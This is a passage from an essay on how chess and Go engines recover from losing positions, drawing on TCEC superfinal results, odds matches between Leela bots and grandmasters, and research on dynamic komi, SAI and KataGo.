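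According to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*, Stockfish won its final in early 2018 with 20 wins, 78 draws and 2 losses. It won the Season 29 final, which ended in April 2026, with 41 wins, 36 draws and 23 losses against Reckless, a newcomer. Its usual opponent in earlier finals was Leela Chess Zero (Leela), a volunteer project that reproduces AlphaZero's methods. *Season 27 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025), from a blog that follows the tournament, reports that Stockfish beat Leela with 35 wins, 47 draws and 18 losses.

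Each engine starts on the worse side in 50 of the 100 games. If the favoured side wins every decisive game, the totals show how often each engine drew from the worse side.

| Engine on the worse side | Drew | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, Season 27 | 32 | 18 |
| Leela, Season 27 | 15 | 35 |
| Stockfish, Season 29 | 27 | 23 |
| Reckless, Season 29 | 9 | 41 |

The assumption seems close to the truth. *Stockfish vs Reckless (TCEC Season 29 Replay)*, by Kovaci, reports fast games between several engines, played from the Season 29 openings. White won 50.4% of the 1,196 games and Black won only 1.6%.

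Stockfish saved bad positions two or three times as often as its opponents did from the same openings, so the ability to recover varies a lot even among superhuman programs. Recovery in these games nearly always meant a draw. An engine that starts with a clear disadvantage hardly ever beats an opponent of similar strength.

The exact percentages depend on which openings Jeroen Noomen selects, and he has reason to pick those on the border between a draw and a win. In Season 20 he arranged them from least to most unbalanced. The English grandmaster Matthew Sadler reports in *The TCEC20 Computer Chess Superfinal* that Stockfish and Leela each won five of the first 70 games. Stockfish then won nine of the last 30 and Leela three, so the share of games with a winner rose from 14% to 40% as the openings got worse for one side. Even from the worst openings, the defending engine still drew most of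 the games.

### Slow wins and single mistakes

Some wins look like a steadily growing lead, and others are decided by one move. Game 68 of the Season 18 final, which Sadler describes in *The TCEC18 Computer Chess Superfinal*, is an example of the first kind. Stockfish evaluated its advantage at 1.64 pawns on move 24, and the figure kept rising. Sadler found it hard to point to any later move where Leela could have done much better. If so, Leela had probably made its decisive mistake before move 24, and the evaluation rose more because the win was becoming clearer than because Stockfish was making new gains.

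Game 14 of the same match was tense but balanced until Leela took a rook away from guarding the back rank to attack an unimportant pawn. Stockfish's evaluation jumped to 3.54 after its next move, and a few moves later it sacrificed a rook to break through. Sadler points out that the combination wouldn't have worked if Leela had been able to pass instead of moving.

Leela's mistake in game 49 of the Season 20 final was harder to correct. The game seemed to be heading for a draw when, on move 78, Leela moved its king into the corner and allowed a knight sacrifice. Sadler tried the position again with longer searches, and Leela chose the same move every time. The ten-step calculation above assumed that a second attempt has a fresh chance of success, but here further attempts repeated the error.

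Engines also differ in how quickly they detect that they are losing. In game 94 of the Season 27 final, Stockfish found a winning line on move 64, with eight pieces left on the board, but Leela's evaluation only began to react on move 71. In game 97 of the Season 20 final, Stockfish evaluated its advantage at 6.15 pawns when Leela evaluated its own disadvantage at 0.88. Part of the gap arises because Leela's figures tend to run lower than Stockfish's for the same position, but Leela had also chosen a risky defence that it wrongly evaluated as good enough to hold.

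Stockfish saved bad positions in ways too different for one fixed defensive scheme to cover. In game 23 of the Season 18 final, it defended passively for 175 moves, helped by a pawn move that gave up Leela's best way of opening the position. In game 40 of the Season 20 final, it sacrificed two pawns to give its pieces more room, which made them just active enough to secure a draw.

### How much a few good moves are worth

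Individual games show that single moves can be decisive, but an experiment can better measure how much results depend on them. In *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, Keren (2026) measured the value of limited cheating. Both players were copies of Stockfish weakened to a rating of 1500, roughly that of a human past the beginner stage. A third copy, at its maximum setting of 3190, could replace a small number of White's moves with its own. Keren averaged each result over a million games.

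| Help for White | White's average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.515 |
| One move at a random time | 0.512 |
| Five moves at random times | 0.585 |
| One move, chosen by a fixed threshold | 0.656 |
| One move, chosen by comparing now with later | 0.705 |
| Two moves, chosen by comparing now with later | 0.822 |
| Four moves, chosen by fixed thresholds | 0.907 |

With a fixed threshold, the helper steps in when its move would raise White's expected score by at least a set amount, which is about 0.2 if the helper has only one move to give. Under the better rule, the helper also predicts the largest gain a later opportunity might bring, and steps in only if acting now would gain at least as much.

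One well-chosen move helped White more than five random ones. Four well-chosen moves were worth about as much as a 400-point rating advantage, although the other moves in the game were still those of a 1500 player. So at this level only a few moves make much difference. The accumulating-lead model describes these games poorly because it spreads the stronger side's advantage evenly over the game.

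The result applies less clearly to stronger players. Weakened Stockfish makes mistakes because random preferences for inferior moves are added to its choices, while a strong engine's errors are rarer and have other causes. Humans also waste more of their advantages. From positions that Keren's method valued at 0.75 for White on move 30, the weakened engines scored 0.81, while humans of about the same rating scored 0.64. From such positions on move 15, the engines scored 0.67 and the humans 0.58. Keren therefore estimates that one well-timed move would give a human a score of about 0.63 instead of 0.71.

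The human figures are encouraging for a program that has fallen behind, because the humans who scored 0.64 were playing opponents of their own strength. A much stronger opponent would make fewer mistakes and punish more of theirs, so their lead would probably shrink faster.

### Equal positions that are not equally hard

An engine's evaluation describes what strong play would achieve, which may differ from what humans achieve. In a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Park tested this on 1,661 opening positions that players on the website Lichess often reach and that Stockfish rated within a tenth of a pawn of equality. Park compared White's results in these positions with the results expected from the players' ratings.

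Some positions favoured White and others Black. The typical difference was small, about two percentage points of White's score. To check that it wasn't noise, Park divided the players' accounts into two groups and tested whether a position's bias in one group predicted its bias in the other. It did, with a slope of 0.69, where 1 would mean the bias carried over fully and 0 not at all. In 71 positions, the bias was at least five points in the same direction in both groups. Games played eight months later showed much the same pattern.

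In the positions with large, repeatable biases, the disfavoured side also took 67% longer over its move than the favoured side. That suggests these positions are harder to play from one side, but Park cannot rule out that players choose their openings and those who enter a particular line may be unusually good at it.

In the previous section, minimax ranked moves A and B equally, although A was much harder for the opponent to answer. Park's data suggest that such differences also exist among positions that a real engine rates as level. These differences are worth only a few points in the opening, so by themselves they couldn't make up for a missing piece. The data don't show how large they become in lopsided positions, where a program that is behind would need them.

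### Measuring mistakes against perfect play

Researchers usually judge an engine's moves with another engine, which may share its errors. Endgames with few pieces allow an exact test. Computers have worked backwards from every possible checkmate to build tablebases, which list the correct result of every position with up to seven pieces, counting kings and pawns. *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022) tested Leela on about 20.7 million positions with three or four pieces. It left out positions in which every move leads to the same result, and counted a move as a mistake only when it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss.

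They compared an early network, which had received only 60 updates from random play, with the strongest of its series in May 2021. Each network chose moves first on instinct, without looking ahead, and then with a search of 400 simulations. Adding up the nine types of endgame they tested gives these error rates:

| Network | Without search | With 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 10% | 0.8% |
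| Strong | 0.23% | 0.0035% |

Training and search each removed most of the mistakes, and together they left 714, or about one in 29,000 positions. The strong network with search made no mistakes when only three pieces were on the board. These networks are old and had a very small search budget, whereas a tournament engine examines far more positions before each move.

Haque and colleagues grouped positions by how many moves it takes to force checkmate, and found that the network without search erred more often in groups that contained fewer positions. They suggest checking whether such positions were also rare in Leela's training games, which would make them unfamiliar in the sense used here. Search corrected every error in positions where mate was near, but left some where it was far away.

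Search can also replace the network's correct first choice with a worse move. If the network overrates the position after a bad move, a short search may settle on that move. In one example, the network slightly preferred a winning pawn move, but searches of up to 1,600 simulations chose a king move that only drew. Leela settled on the pawn move after about 2,700 simulations. In another position, both the network and the shorter searches were wrong, and Leela needed about 12,000 simulations to find a winning move. Haque and colleagues report that a long enough search fixed such errors in the endgames they analysed, whereas search did not correct Leela's king move in game 49.

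Some engine failures are not errors of chess judgement. In game 43 of the Season 28 final, Leela had a drawn position but lost because it ran out of time after a long stretch of aimless moves. *Season 28 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025) attributes the loss to a probable bug in Leela's time management.

### Blocked positions

Engines also tend to misjudge fortresses, positions in which the side with less material shuts the opponent out and can safely move back and forth indefinitely. An engine with extra material may search thirty moves ahead, still have that material at the end of every line, and score the position as winning. A human can sometimes see at once that there is no way in. The game then heads towards a draw under the fifty-move rule, which applies when both players have made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move.

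In game 34 of the Season 18 final, Stockfish had a queen and two pawns against three smaller pieces. It rated its advantage at 2.41 pawns after its 21st move, and Sadler notes that the figure was still rising 20 moves later, when Leela had established a fortress. In the Season 27 final, Stockfish for a while rated a queen-against-rook ending as a win for itself, although the position was a fortress. Leela made a similar mistake in game 91 of the Season 28 final, where it still rated its position as better when a blocked game ended under the fifty-move rule.

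Engines also make the opposite mistake. In game 84 of the Season 27 final, Leela seemed to have a fortress and rated the position as close to level. Stockfish manoeuvred for a very long time, then on move 74 forced Leela's bishop off the diagonal it was guarding, and won. A position that looks blocked may still be winnable with a plan that extends beyond the defender's search.

A winning engine that exchanges into a fortress may give up the win without any drop in its evaluation. The side that is behind can use this weakness to recover, and a human can do so as well as an engine can.

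### Why these mistakes seldom cost games against humans

An engine that misjudges a fortress usually drops only half a point, because it has more material and is unlikely to lose. Small endgames are even less dangerous, since an engine with access to tablebases can look up the correct move. In the TCEC final, the organisers end a game when it reaches a position that the tablebases cover. *Season 27 superfinal statistics* (2025) reports that 34% of that season's games ended this way.

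When an engine's mistake gives a human a winning position, the human still has to win it. Suppose an engine makes such a mistake in one game out of twenty, and the human must then play 40 moves, each with a 95% chance of being good enough. The human gets through all 40 about 13% of the time, so the engine loses roughly one game in 150. These numbers are again only an illustration, and a simple position would leave fewer chances to go wrong. But they show how an engine can make real mistakes and still have an almost perfect record against people. In the engine finals, the opponent wins such positions far more reliably, so the same kind of mistake loses the game.

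This protection fails against a player who can bring about the same misjudged position in every game, as opponents of Go programs later learned to do.

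## Chess engines that start the game short of material

An odds game gives the human a winning position from the first move. A given handicap sets the engine back by the same amount every time, so the results show how large a setback it can overcome against a given class of opponent. The setbacks are much larger than those in the engine finals, but the opponents are much weaker.

### An amateur against Stockfish

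In 2023 titotal, the amateur rated about 1100, tried several handicaps against Stockfish 14. At queen odds, titotal won the first three games and lost only one of ten, after blundering a queen. At odds of two bishops, each side won two games. At rook odds, titotal lost about 20 games in a row before drawing one and needed about 30 more to win one, and at knight odds titotal had no realistic chance.

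The human's method at queen odds was to exchange pieces at every opportunity and avoid large blunders by keeping pieces protected and trying nothing clever. By the usual values (queen 9, rook 5, bishop and knight 3, pawn 1), the human starts with 39 points to Stockfish's 30, a 30% lead. Once all the bishops and knights are gone, the count is 27 to 18, a 50% lead. Exchanges also make the game safer for the human, because Stockfish needs several pieces working together to set a trap. Stockfish won pawns and sometimes a whole piece, but it ran out of attackers before winning back the value of a queen.

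Rook odds were far harder for titotal than two-bishop odds, although two bishops are nominally worth only one point more than a rook. A rook starts in the corner and usually does little until the board opens up, so the two sides had roughly equal forces in play early in the game. By the time the extra rook could join in, Stockfish had usually won back most of the difference.

These are small samples, and at rook odds titotal stopped after the first win. Lichess's strongest setting also gave Stockfish only a second per move, although more time did not save it at queen odds. A more serious limitation is that Stockfish looks for the moves that would work best against another strong engine. Uri Blass, who organises odds matches, gave an old example in the forum discussion that followed Kaufman's *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match* (2024). The Soviet program Kaissa once gave up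 a rook for nothing, because the natural king move would have let its opponent sacrifice a queen and force checkmate. A human might have missed the sacrifice, so the king move left Kaissa a small chance, which was better than the practically hopeless position it had after losing the rook. Blass gave the position to Komodo, another leading engine, and it gave up the rook too. This is the same choice as the one between moves A and B described earlier, and an engine that chooses as Kaissa did will recover less often against humans than it could.

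### Knight odds against grandmasters

At first, a knight was too large a handicap for engines playing grandmasters. In *Knight Slays Dragon*, the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon describes beating Komodo 5–1 at these odds in rapid games in 2020. He lost the first game after giving back the extra piece in the opening, then won the next five. Komodo's rating was about 900 points higher than his, which would give it an expected score above 99% in a normal game. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports that a later version, Komodo Dragon, won 3, drew 8 and lost 10 games in its three matches against grandmasters.

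Since 2024, volunteers from the Leela project have run versions of Leela on Lichess that specialise in odds games. The first used a contempt setting, which makes the engine prefer positions where a weaker player is likely to err. Later ones use networks trained on odds games. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who previously worked on Komodo, runs most of these bots on his home computers.

The table gives Leela's main results at knight odds. A time limit of 3+2 gives each player three minutes for the whole game plus two seconds for each move. Bullet games allow each player about a minute, blitz games have limits like 3+2, rapid games have limits like 15+10, and classical games last an hour or more.

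| Human opponent | Date | Time limit | Leela won | Drew | Leela lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Navara | March 2024 | 5+3, 3+2 and 3+1 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Aleksandr Lenderman | Autumn 2024 | 15+10 | 14 | 2 | 2 |
| Awonder Liang, slower games | December 2024 | 10+5 and 8+3 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Awonder Liang, faster games | December 2024 | 3+2 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Joel Benjamin | January 2025 | 60+30 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
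| Hikaru Nakamura | May 2025 | 3+2 | 13 | 2 | 1 |

Navara and Liang had almost the same rating, so their blitz games against the bot make a useful comparison. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports that Navara won four games, drew one and lost one at 3+2 in March. Nine months later, Liang won none, drew four and lost six at the same speed and handicap. Navara had prepared unusually well, but most of the difference probably came from the bot's new network.

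If a draw counts as a recovery, the specialised bot recovered in 50 of its 56 games against Lenderman, Liang, Benjamin and Nakamura. The Lenderman match was unofficial, however, and Benjamin and Liang did much better when they had more time. Benjamin, a former US champion then rated 2473, had at least an hour for each game while Leela moved in a second or two. Blass (2025), in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, quotes Kaufman's account of the result. Benjamin won the first two games but none of the other six, and Leela drew the last one from a losing endgame. After the first three games, the operators let the bot search 50% more positions per move, and it won the rest of the match 3–2. Kaufman accepted that the improvement could have been luck.

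Nakamura was ranked second in the world when he lost 14–2, a result that The Spectator Australia's *Man and machine* (2025) also reports. He won the first game but later lost ten in a row. He still did better than other players in the world's top 50, who had scored only 4% in 80 games against the same version, without a win, according to *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (Kaufman, 2025). Kaufman guessed that Nakamura would be about level with the bot at 10+5.

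### Larger handicaps

The most careful test at a slow time limit took place in Jerusalem on 29 November 2025. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*, the players met in person, which ruled out computer help, and were offered prize money for wins and draws. The humans had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to twelve games at once. In 31 games at rook odds, Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5, a score of 71%. The 17 humans who played at these odds were rated between 1900 and 2463.

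That score corresponds to a rating of 2321 for Leela without its rook. Against the nine titled players, its rating was 2417. Twelve of the seventeen humans were aged between 12 and 23, and young players are often stronger than their ratings indicate, so both figures may be too low.

From these and other games, the operators estimate that Leela would be evenly matched at a classical time limit with a human rated about 2600 at knight odds, 2400 at rook odds and 2000 at two-knight odds. The decline is gradual, as it should be for a robust program, but the first and last figures are little more than informed guesses. Leela played only two games in Jerusalem at knight odds and won both. In five games at two-knight odds, it won one, drew three (one because of a computer crash) and lost one.

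The difference between knight odds and rook odds also turned out to be small in blitz. Nakamura had expected rook odds to help him much more than they did. Playing the Leela bot at 3+2 in mid-2025, he won two games, drew five and lost seven, although he moved first in eight of the fourteen. Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, notes that the bot had slightly better hardware than in the knight-odds match.

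Leela's operators offered $300 to the first strong titled player who could finish ahead over 30 consecutive blitz games, starting each game with an extra queen but one knight fewer. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games, most of which gave each player three minutes with no added time. The operators then added one second per move. Several grandmasters still failed, and only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's strongest blitz players, won the prize. He won 20–14 overall, despite a losing record on his first day. The next best, the international master Felix Xie, lost 32–25.

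On 21 March 2026, the operators opened a similar challenge at two-knight odds and 3+0, to be won by the first player with at least ten wins and more wins than losses overall. Kaufman expected that the winner would need to be about as strong as Xiong, although the international master Kacper Drozdowski had already beaten the bot convincingly in test games at 3+1.

### How a winning position is lost

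In Jerusalem, Leela usually narrowed the deficit gradually until the human made a serious mistake that made the game close. It then won through the human's smaller errors. Most of the serious mistakes came in complicated positions that a master could normally work out with enough time, and few were simple oversights. Leela kept creating such positions until the human missed something or ran short of time.

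Leela can recover even when it is further behind in material than its original handicap. In *GM David Navara*, Sadler (2024) describes games in which it gave up pawns on top of the missing knight, in return for space and time. Its remaining pawns then advanced and left the opponent's extra pieces with few useful squares. In one blitz game, an opponent rated 2354 tried to break the attack by offering the extra piece for a pawn. Leela declined, kept advancing, and trapped a rook nine moves later. By then, the opponent's knight and bishop were so inactive that the extra piece hardly mattered.

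Such games don't fully fit either of the simple models in the previous section. Leela builds pressure gradually, as in the model of a growing lead, but much of the recovery usually comes from a serious mistake by the human. How much each contributes depends on the handicap. A human who loses a piece at rook odds has only a small advantage left against a far stronger opponent, while at queen odds the human can lose a piece and still be winning easily. Kaufman says that human losses at full queen odds usually include a fairly obvious blunder, but that the bot sometimes outplays the human gradually after a smaller mistake.

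According to the Leela Chess Zero project, nobody in Jerusalem won at rook odds with a Lichess accuracy score below 97%, while some players lost with 90–92% and some drew with 94%. Winning did require very good play, but comparing these scores is a partly circular way to judge how much room for error the humans had, because Lichess calculates accuracy from how much each move reduces a player's winning chances. Someone who keeps a winning position to the end will usually have kept those reductions small, while anyone who loses must have given up the whole advantage, through one large mistake or several smaller ones. The 97% figure also comes from only five games.

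### Time and simplification

Extra thinking time helps only the human, because the bots move quickly whatever the time limit. It made a large difference to Liang, who scored 2.5 out of 4 in his slower games but 2 out of 10 at 3+2. At rook odds, Leela's blitz results against top-50 grandmasters correspond to a rating of 2909, almost 600 points above its rating in Jerusalem. The comparison is rough because Leela faced different opponents in the two sets of games. By standard estimates, human play at these speeds usually differs by around 500 points, which suggests that a handicap makes time a little more important.

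A simple calculation shows why that could happen. Suppose a human makes serious errors at random, averaging 1.5 per blitz game and 0.5 per slow game. If one serious error is enough to cancel the handicap, this happens in 78% of blitz games and 39% of slow ones. If it takes two, the figures are 44% and 9%. The extra time therefore halves the chance of losing the handicap when one error is enough, and cuts it by about four-fifths when it takes two.

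At queen odds, the time control can change who usually wins. In games with one minute per player and no increment, the queen-odds bot won 338, drew 50 and lost 58 against players with Lichess bullet ratings above 3000 between November 2024 and January 2025. Kaufman, who was 78, writes in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that he generally loses to the bot at blitz but wins at rapid. An increment of one second per move can also help the human a great deal. Beating the queen-for-knight bot took more than 70 moves on average, and over 70 moves that increment gives a player who starts with three minutes almost 40% more time.

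Navara's match included both a good method and the effects of running out of time. He studied more than 250 of the bot's games and prepared five rules:

- keep the king safe;
- exchange queens when possible;
- keep the position simple and quiet;
- avoid weaknesses that would matter later;
- watch the clock.

He won the first two games easily at 5+3, then shortened the time limit to give Leela more of a chance. In game 4 he had a winning advantage for most of the game, but with little time left he couldn't deal with a breakthrough in the centre. In game 6, Leela escaped defeat by stalemate, a draw in which the player to move has no legal move but isn't in check. In game 7, at 3+1, he lost on time in a position that had already turned against him. He won the last two games by exchanging the right pieces and blocking all of Leela's attempts to open the position.

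Smerdon went further and gave up material to simplify. In his second game, he gave up one pawn to exchange queens, then a second to exchange a pair of rooks. From the fourth game on, he used an opening that fixes the pawns in the centre. This limited the tactics and suited his extra knight, since knights can jump over blocked pawns. His last two wins were slow, taking 103 and 85 moves, but Komodo had few ways to complicate the position.

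Blocked positions don't always help the human. The queen-for-knight bot often steered the game into them, because its opponents had trouble winning without giving material back. Smerdon's approach worked because he could still break through at the end. A human who can't break through will draw at best, which is a good result for a bot that began without a queen.

Even a beginner can beat the engine by exchanging pieces if it starts with enough of them missing. In the comments on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a reader who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess describes playing the bot when it started without its bishops and knights. The reader protected pieces, exchanged whenever possible, and won on about the ninth attempt, after one stalemate. Once the bot had only one or two pieces left, the reader could check each of its possible moves for danger.

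### How far to trust the scores

By December 2025, the Leela odds bots had played more than a million games on Lichess. A sample this large removes most of the noise from luck, but not the bias that comes from players choosing whether to play, at what odds and for how long. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, an independent analysis of many handicaps, argues that the results are skewed in Leela's favour. People who start winning regularly may stop or choose a harder handicap, while people who keep losing remain interested. Many players also copy Leela's fast play and make more mistakes than they would against a human. Because the games are unrated and a rematch is always available, players may also resign sooner than usual. The analyst guesses that these effects inflate Leela's estimated ratings by a couple of hundred points.

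Some players bias the results in the opposite direction by playing until they succeed. One commenter played about 70 games at queen odds and stopped once their score rose above 50%. A strong grandmaster played almost forty blitz games at knight odds until he won one. ArnieChipmunk, a Lichess blogger, beat the knight-odds bot with a prepared gambit after several failed attempts. Counting only the successful attempts would make the bot look much weaker than it is. In the discussion of the Benjamin match, Vincent Lejeune reports that Anthony Wirig failed to beat the knight-odds bot in 169 attempts.

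Draws are also hard to interpret. The settings assume an opponent good enough to score 50% at the given odds, so Leela often allows a draw by repetition if the opening has gone badly. Weaker humans tend to accept the draw while stronger ones play on, which helps explain why Leela's performance rating in Jerusalem was higher against titled players. Some of Leela's recoveries were therefore draws that a human accepted from a winning position rather than risk losing. Players had less reason to do this in the queen-for-knight challenge, where a draw did little to help anyone win the prize.

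The people who report most of these results also run the bots. Their counts leave out some games that Leela lost because of crashes or reboots, which is reasonable in a test of chess skill but would not be in a test of the whole system's reliability. Lichess makes the games public, so others can check the claims. For example, when Kaufman reported that an anonymous grandmaster had lost 5.5–4.5 at a rapid time limit, Blass pointed out that one of the losses was a blitz game and that the rapid games were tied 4.5–4.5.

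In *Queen for Knight challenge*, Christopher Whittington (2026), a chess programmer since 1980, argued that blitz results prove little because crude errors are so easy to make at that speed. He asked for games of half an hour or an hour. Kaufman replied that it is hard to persuade titled players to play long games for small prizes, and that longer games make undetected cheating more likely. He also said that simple tactics decided some of Leela's wins, but that in others small errors added up. Whittington asked for a selection of games without the simple blunders. Kaufman had not made one, and said that automatic sorting would be difficult because a player may blunder only after using up most of their time on earlier problems.

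Leela scored well at rook odds in Jerusalem even though its opponents had plenty of time, which partly answers Whittington's objection. But those opponents were mostly well below grandmaster strength. The main evidence from games against a grandmaster at a classical time limit is still Benjamin's eight-game match, which he won.

### Imperfect and perfect opponents

Leela would almost certainly lose from all these starting positions against an opponent who never made a serious mistake. Graham Laight noted in the same discussion that the queen-for-knight bot can't win or draw unless the human makes a mistake. The odds results therefore measure how often Leela can get humans to make the mistakes it needs. If the loss of a knight is treated as Leela's own mistake, the chance that it cannot be repaired, *f*, was about 0.06 against Nakamura at blitz and 0.25 against Benjamin at a classical time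 limit. It would probably be close to 1 against a full-strength Stockfish.

Some of what Leela does would still make sense against engines. Kaufman argues that the side with less material should avoid even exchanges against any opponent, because a deficit of 9 to 8 is better than one of 5 to 4. He says testing has shown that the odds bots do far better than ordinary engines in odds games against programs trained on human play, but he expects a smaller advantage against traditional engines. Against an engine, though, good defense may only delay the loss. Even in the engine finals, where many openings were close to the border between a draw and a loss, the defending side hardly ever won, and a missing knight puts a position well beyond that border.

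The effect of losing material also depends on the opponent's skill. Kaufman, quoted by titotal, estimates that a knight is worth around 1,000 rating points if the weaker player is an international master, perhaps 600 if they are rated 1800, and only about 50 if they play like an average eight-year-old. A beginner soon loses a piece anyway, so starting with an extra one makes little difference.

Odds games also make one part of recovery unusually easy, because the program doesn't have to detect that it is losing. The operators know which piece will be missing, choose a network trained for that handicap, and supply opening moves that have worked against humans from the same position. Even with this preparation, small changes in the handicap can matter. In the Benjamin match, Leela scored evenly without its king's knight but struggled without its queen's knight. An engine that loses a knight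 by misjudging a position mid-game has no such preparation, and it may keep playing as if nothing were wrong until its evaluation reflects the loss.

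## How programs were made to play well from behind

Leela's developers had to change the program's training, evaluation and search before it played well with a piece missing. The resulting bots beat grandmasters at knight odds. General strength at chess was not enough, since Komodo had it too and lost to Smerdon at the same odds. Go programmers had met the same problem more than ten years earlier, because handicap games are common in Go and otherwise strong programs played them badly.

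### Why moves look alike when the score is lopsided

Before neural networks, the best Go programs used Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) and evaluated a position by playing it out to the end many times with quick, partly random moves. They recorded who won each trial game but ignored the margin.

As a made-up example, suppose a player who expects to finish *m* points ahead wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−*m*/2)), where *m* is negative for a player who is behind. The table compares a move that gains two points with one that gains nothing. The last column shows how many trial games each move needs before the difference between them is twice its standard error, which is roughly when it can be distinguished from luck.

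| Effect of the better move | Chance of winning without it | Chance with it | Trial games needed per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 point behind to 1 ahead | 38% | 62% | 30 |
| From 10 points behind to 8 behind | 0.7% | 1.8% | 760 |
| From 20 points behind to 18 behind | 0.005% | 0.012% | 110,000 |

The same numbers of trial games apply to a player who is ahead by those margins. The minimax player described earlier assigns the same value to every losing move, while for this program the moves differ in value, but by too little for it to measure.

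The estimated chance of winning flattens out in the same way for real handicaps. According to *Standard Go Positions with AI Evaluations*, a fifth handicap stone raises Black's expected lead from 40.3 points to 53.8, but Black's chance of winning rises only from 99.8% to 99.9%.

When the real differences between moves are so small, errors in the evaluation determine which one the program plays. A program that is far behind may make a threat that works only if the opponent ignores it, because the partly random opponent in its trial games often does, but a strong human will answer it. A program that is far ahead gives points away, since it wins nearly all its trial games whatever it plays. Baudiš (2011) called the results in such positions unstable and unreasonable, and observed that a handicap in the program's favour is in some sense a disadvantage against a strong human.

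### Shifting the score

Baudiš tested a remedy called dynamic komi. Komi is the bonus, typically 7.5 points, that White receives for moving second. With dynamic komi, the program adds an imaginary bonus to its own score in each trial game before recording the winner. If it is 20 points behind and gives itself 20 points, it counts every real loss by less than 20 as a win. About half the trial games then count as wins, so a two-point gain shows up as clearly as in a level game.

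The imaginary bonus also changes the program's goal. With the bonus still in place at the end, the program might aim only to lose by 10 points instead of 20, so it has to phase the bonus out as the game goes on or keep adjusting it to the position. Until then, it plays solid moves and stays close enough to take advantage if a weaker opponent makes mistakes.

In *Finding Optimal Variations using Difference Games in MCTS*, Nakamura and Ishida (2015) listed poor endgame play in nearly won positions among the defects of the strongest programs. They judged dynamic komi and its later refinements insufficient, and proposed a different way to compare endgame moves, based on combinatorial game theory.

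### A chance of winning for every score

Neural networks made the trial games unnecessary, but the best-known programs still maximised the chance of winning. AlphaGo's network had learned to estimate that chance for only one komi, so it couldn't estimate it with 20 extra points.

Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019), in *SAI*, presented a Go program whose network covers every komi. It estimates the chance of winning with *x* bonus points as

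1 / (1 + e^(−β(α + *x*))),

where α is the expected margin on the board and β is larger when that margin is more certain. The formula in the made-up example above has the same shape, with β = 0.5.

The result of a training game shows only who won at one komi. To teach the network about other scores, Morandin and colleagues started about a third of the training games from positions in the middle of earlier games, and reset the komi so that the program rated both sides' chances as equal. A position that was hopeless at the original komi could therefore start a close game. In earlier work on a 7×7 board, they could not accurately estimate α and β without these branched games.

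During play, a setting called λ (lambda) controls how far the program's evaluation departs from its real chance of winning. At λ = 0 it uses the real chance. At higher values, in the simplest version, it averages the chance of winning over a range of bonuses to its score. The range runs from no bonus to the bonus that would move the current position's chance a fraction λ of the way to 50%. If the real chance is 2%, the range ends at the bonus that would bring it to 26% for λ = 0.5, or to 50% for λ = 1.

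Morandin and colleagues trained SAI on a 9×9 board and chose three strong networks to test. The opponents were these same three networks and three from earlier in training. Even the weakest of the earlier networks was better than a strong amateur, though below professional level. The table shows how often the strong networks won, on average, when they gave away points at λ = 0.

| Points given away | Against itself | Strongest earlier network | Middle network | Weakest network |
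|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 72% | 81% | 97% |
| 2 | 23% | 53% | 84% | 94% |
| 4 | 15% | 24% | 74% | 84% |
| 6 | 6% | 8% | 51% | 64% |
| 8 | 2% | 2% | 6% | 16% |

With a six-point handicap, the program was evenly matched against the middle network but had almost no chance against an equally strong opponent. Results do not always worsen gradually, as two more points cut its score against the middle network from 51% to 6%. That may have more to do with the game than with the program, since a small board gives the opponent few chances to make mistakes.

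The researchers put the strong networks in four positions from which they seldom beat the weakest network at λ = 0. In the hardest, the strong network played White with a komi of 6.5, and Black started with two extra stones. Two of the three strong networks won less than 5% of these games at λ = 0, but won 12.0% and 22.5% at λ = 0.5. The third won more than they did at λ = 0 and did not improve. Raising λ to 1 brought no further gain. With 400 games per setting, the two increases are unlikely to be due to luck. But λ = 0.5 had inconsistent effects in the three less extreme positions, so there is clear evidence for the method only in the hardest position, and only with two networks.

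Against an equal opponent, the same setting lowered the win rate. When a strong network played Black against itself, at a komi that favours White, it won 30% of games at λ = 0, 22.5% at λ = 0.5 and 11.5% at λ = 1. Morandin and colleagues then used the higher λ values only in positions where the program rated its chances above 50%, and the win rates returned to 31.7% and 29.3%. Most of the drop had therefore come from positions where the program was behind and chose its moves as if the game were closer than it was.

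Two strong amateurs also looked for loose play by the side that is ahead. They examined 40 wins against the weakest network without knowing which program had played them. Twenty were by SAI with a high λ and twenty by Leela Zero, an open-source Go program that maximises only its chance of winning. The amateurs found no inferior moves by the winner in 18 of SAI's games and 11 of Leela Zero's. SAI won by 16.0 points on average and Leela Zero by 6.3. But Leela Zero had won all 200 games in the full set, while SAI had won 194, so loose play does no harm as long as the program really is winning.

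SAI played its games against humans at λ = 0. Oh Chimin, a Korean amateur of roughly professional strength, lost four games out of five, including the last, in which he had a six-point advantage. In the third game, SAI was behind until he missed a winning sequence at move 30. He repeated the opening in the fourth game, with two more points in his favour. SAI chose a different move at move 16, because its choices depend on the komi, but he won anyway. Morandin and colleagues suspect that SAI's ability to win from bad positions comes from the moves its network learned to suggest in the branched games, but they had not tested this.

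### KataGo's training

Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, took a related approach with KataGo, another open-source program. Its network learns from the result of each training game, the final score, and which side ended up with each point of the board. If a player lost by misjudging one corner, the ownership of that corner helps locate the error, which the result alone cannot do. In Wu's comparison runs, adding score and ownership made training more efficient, even after the network had become strong.

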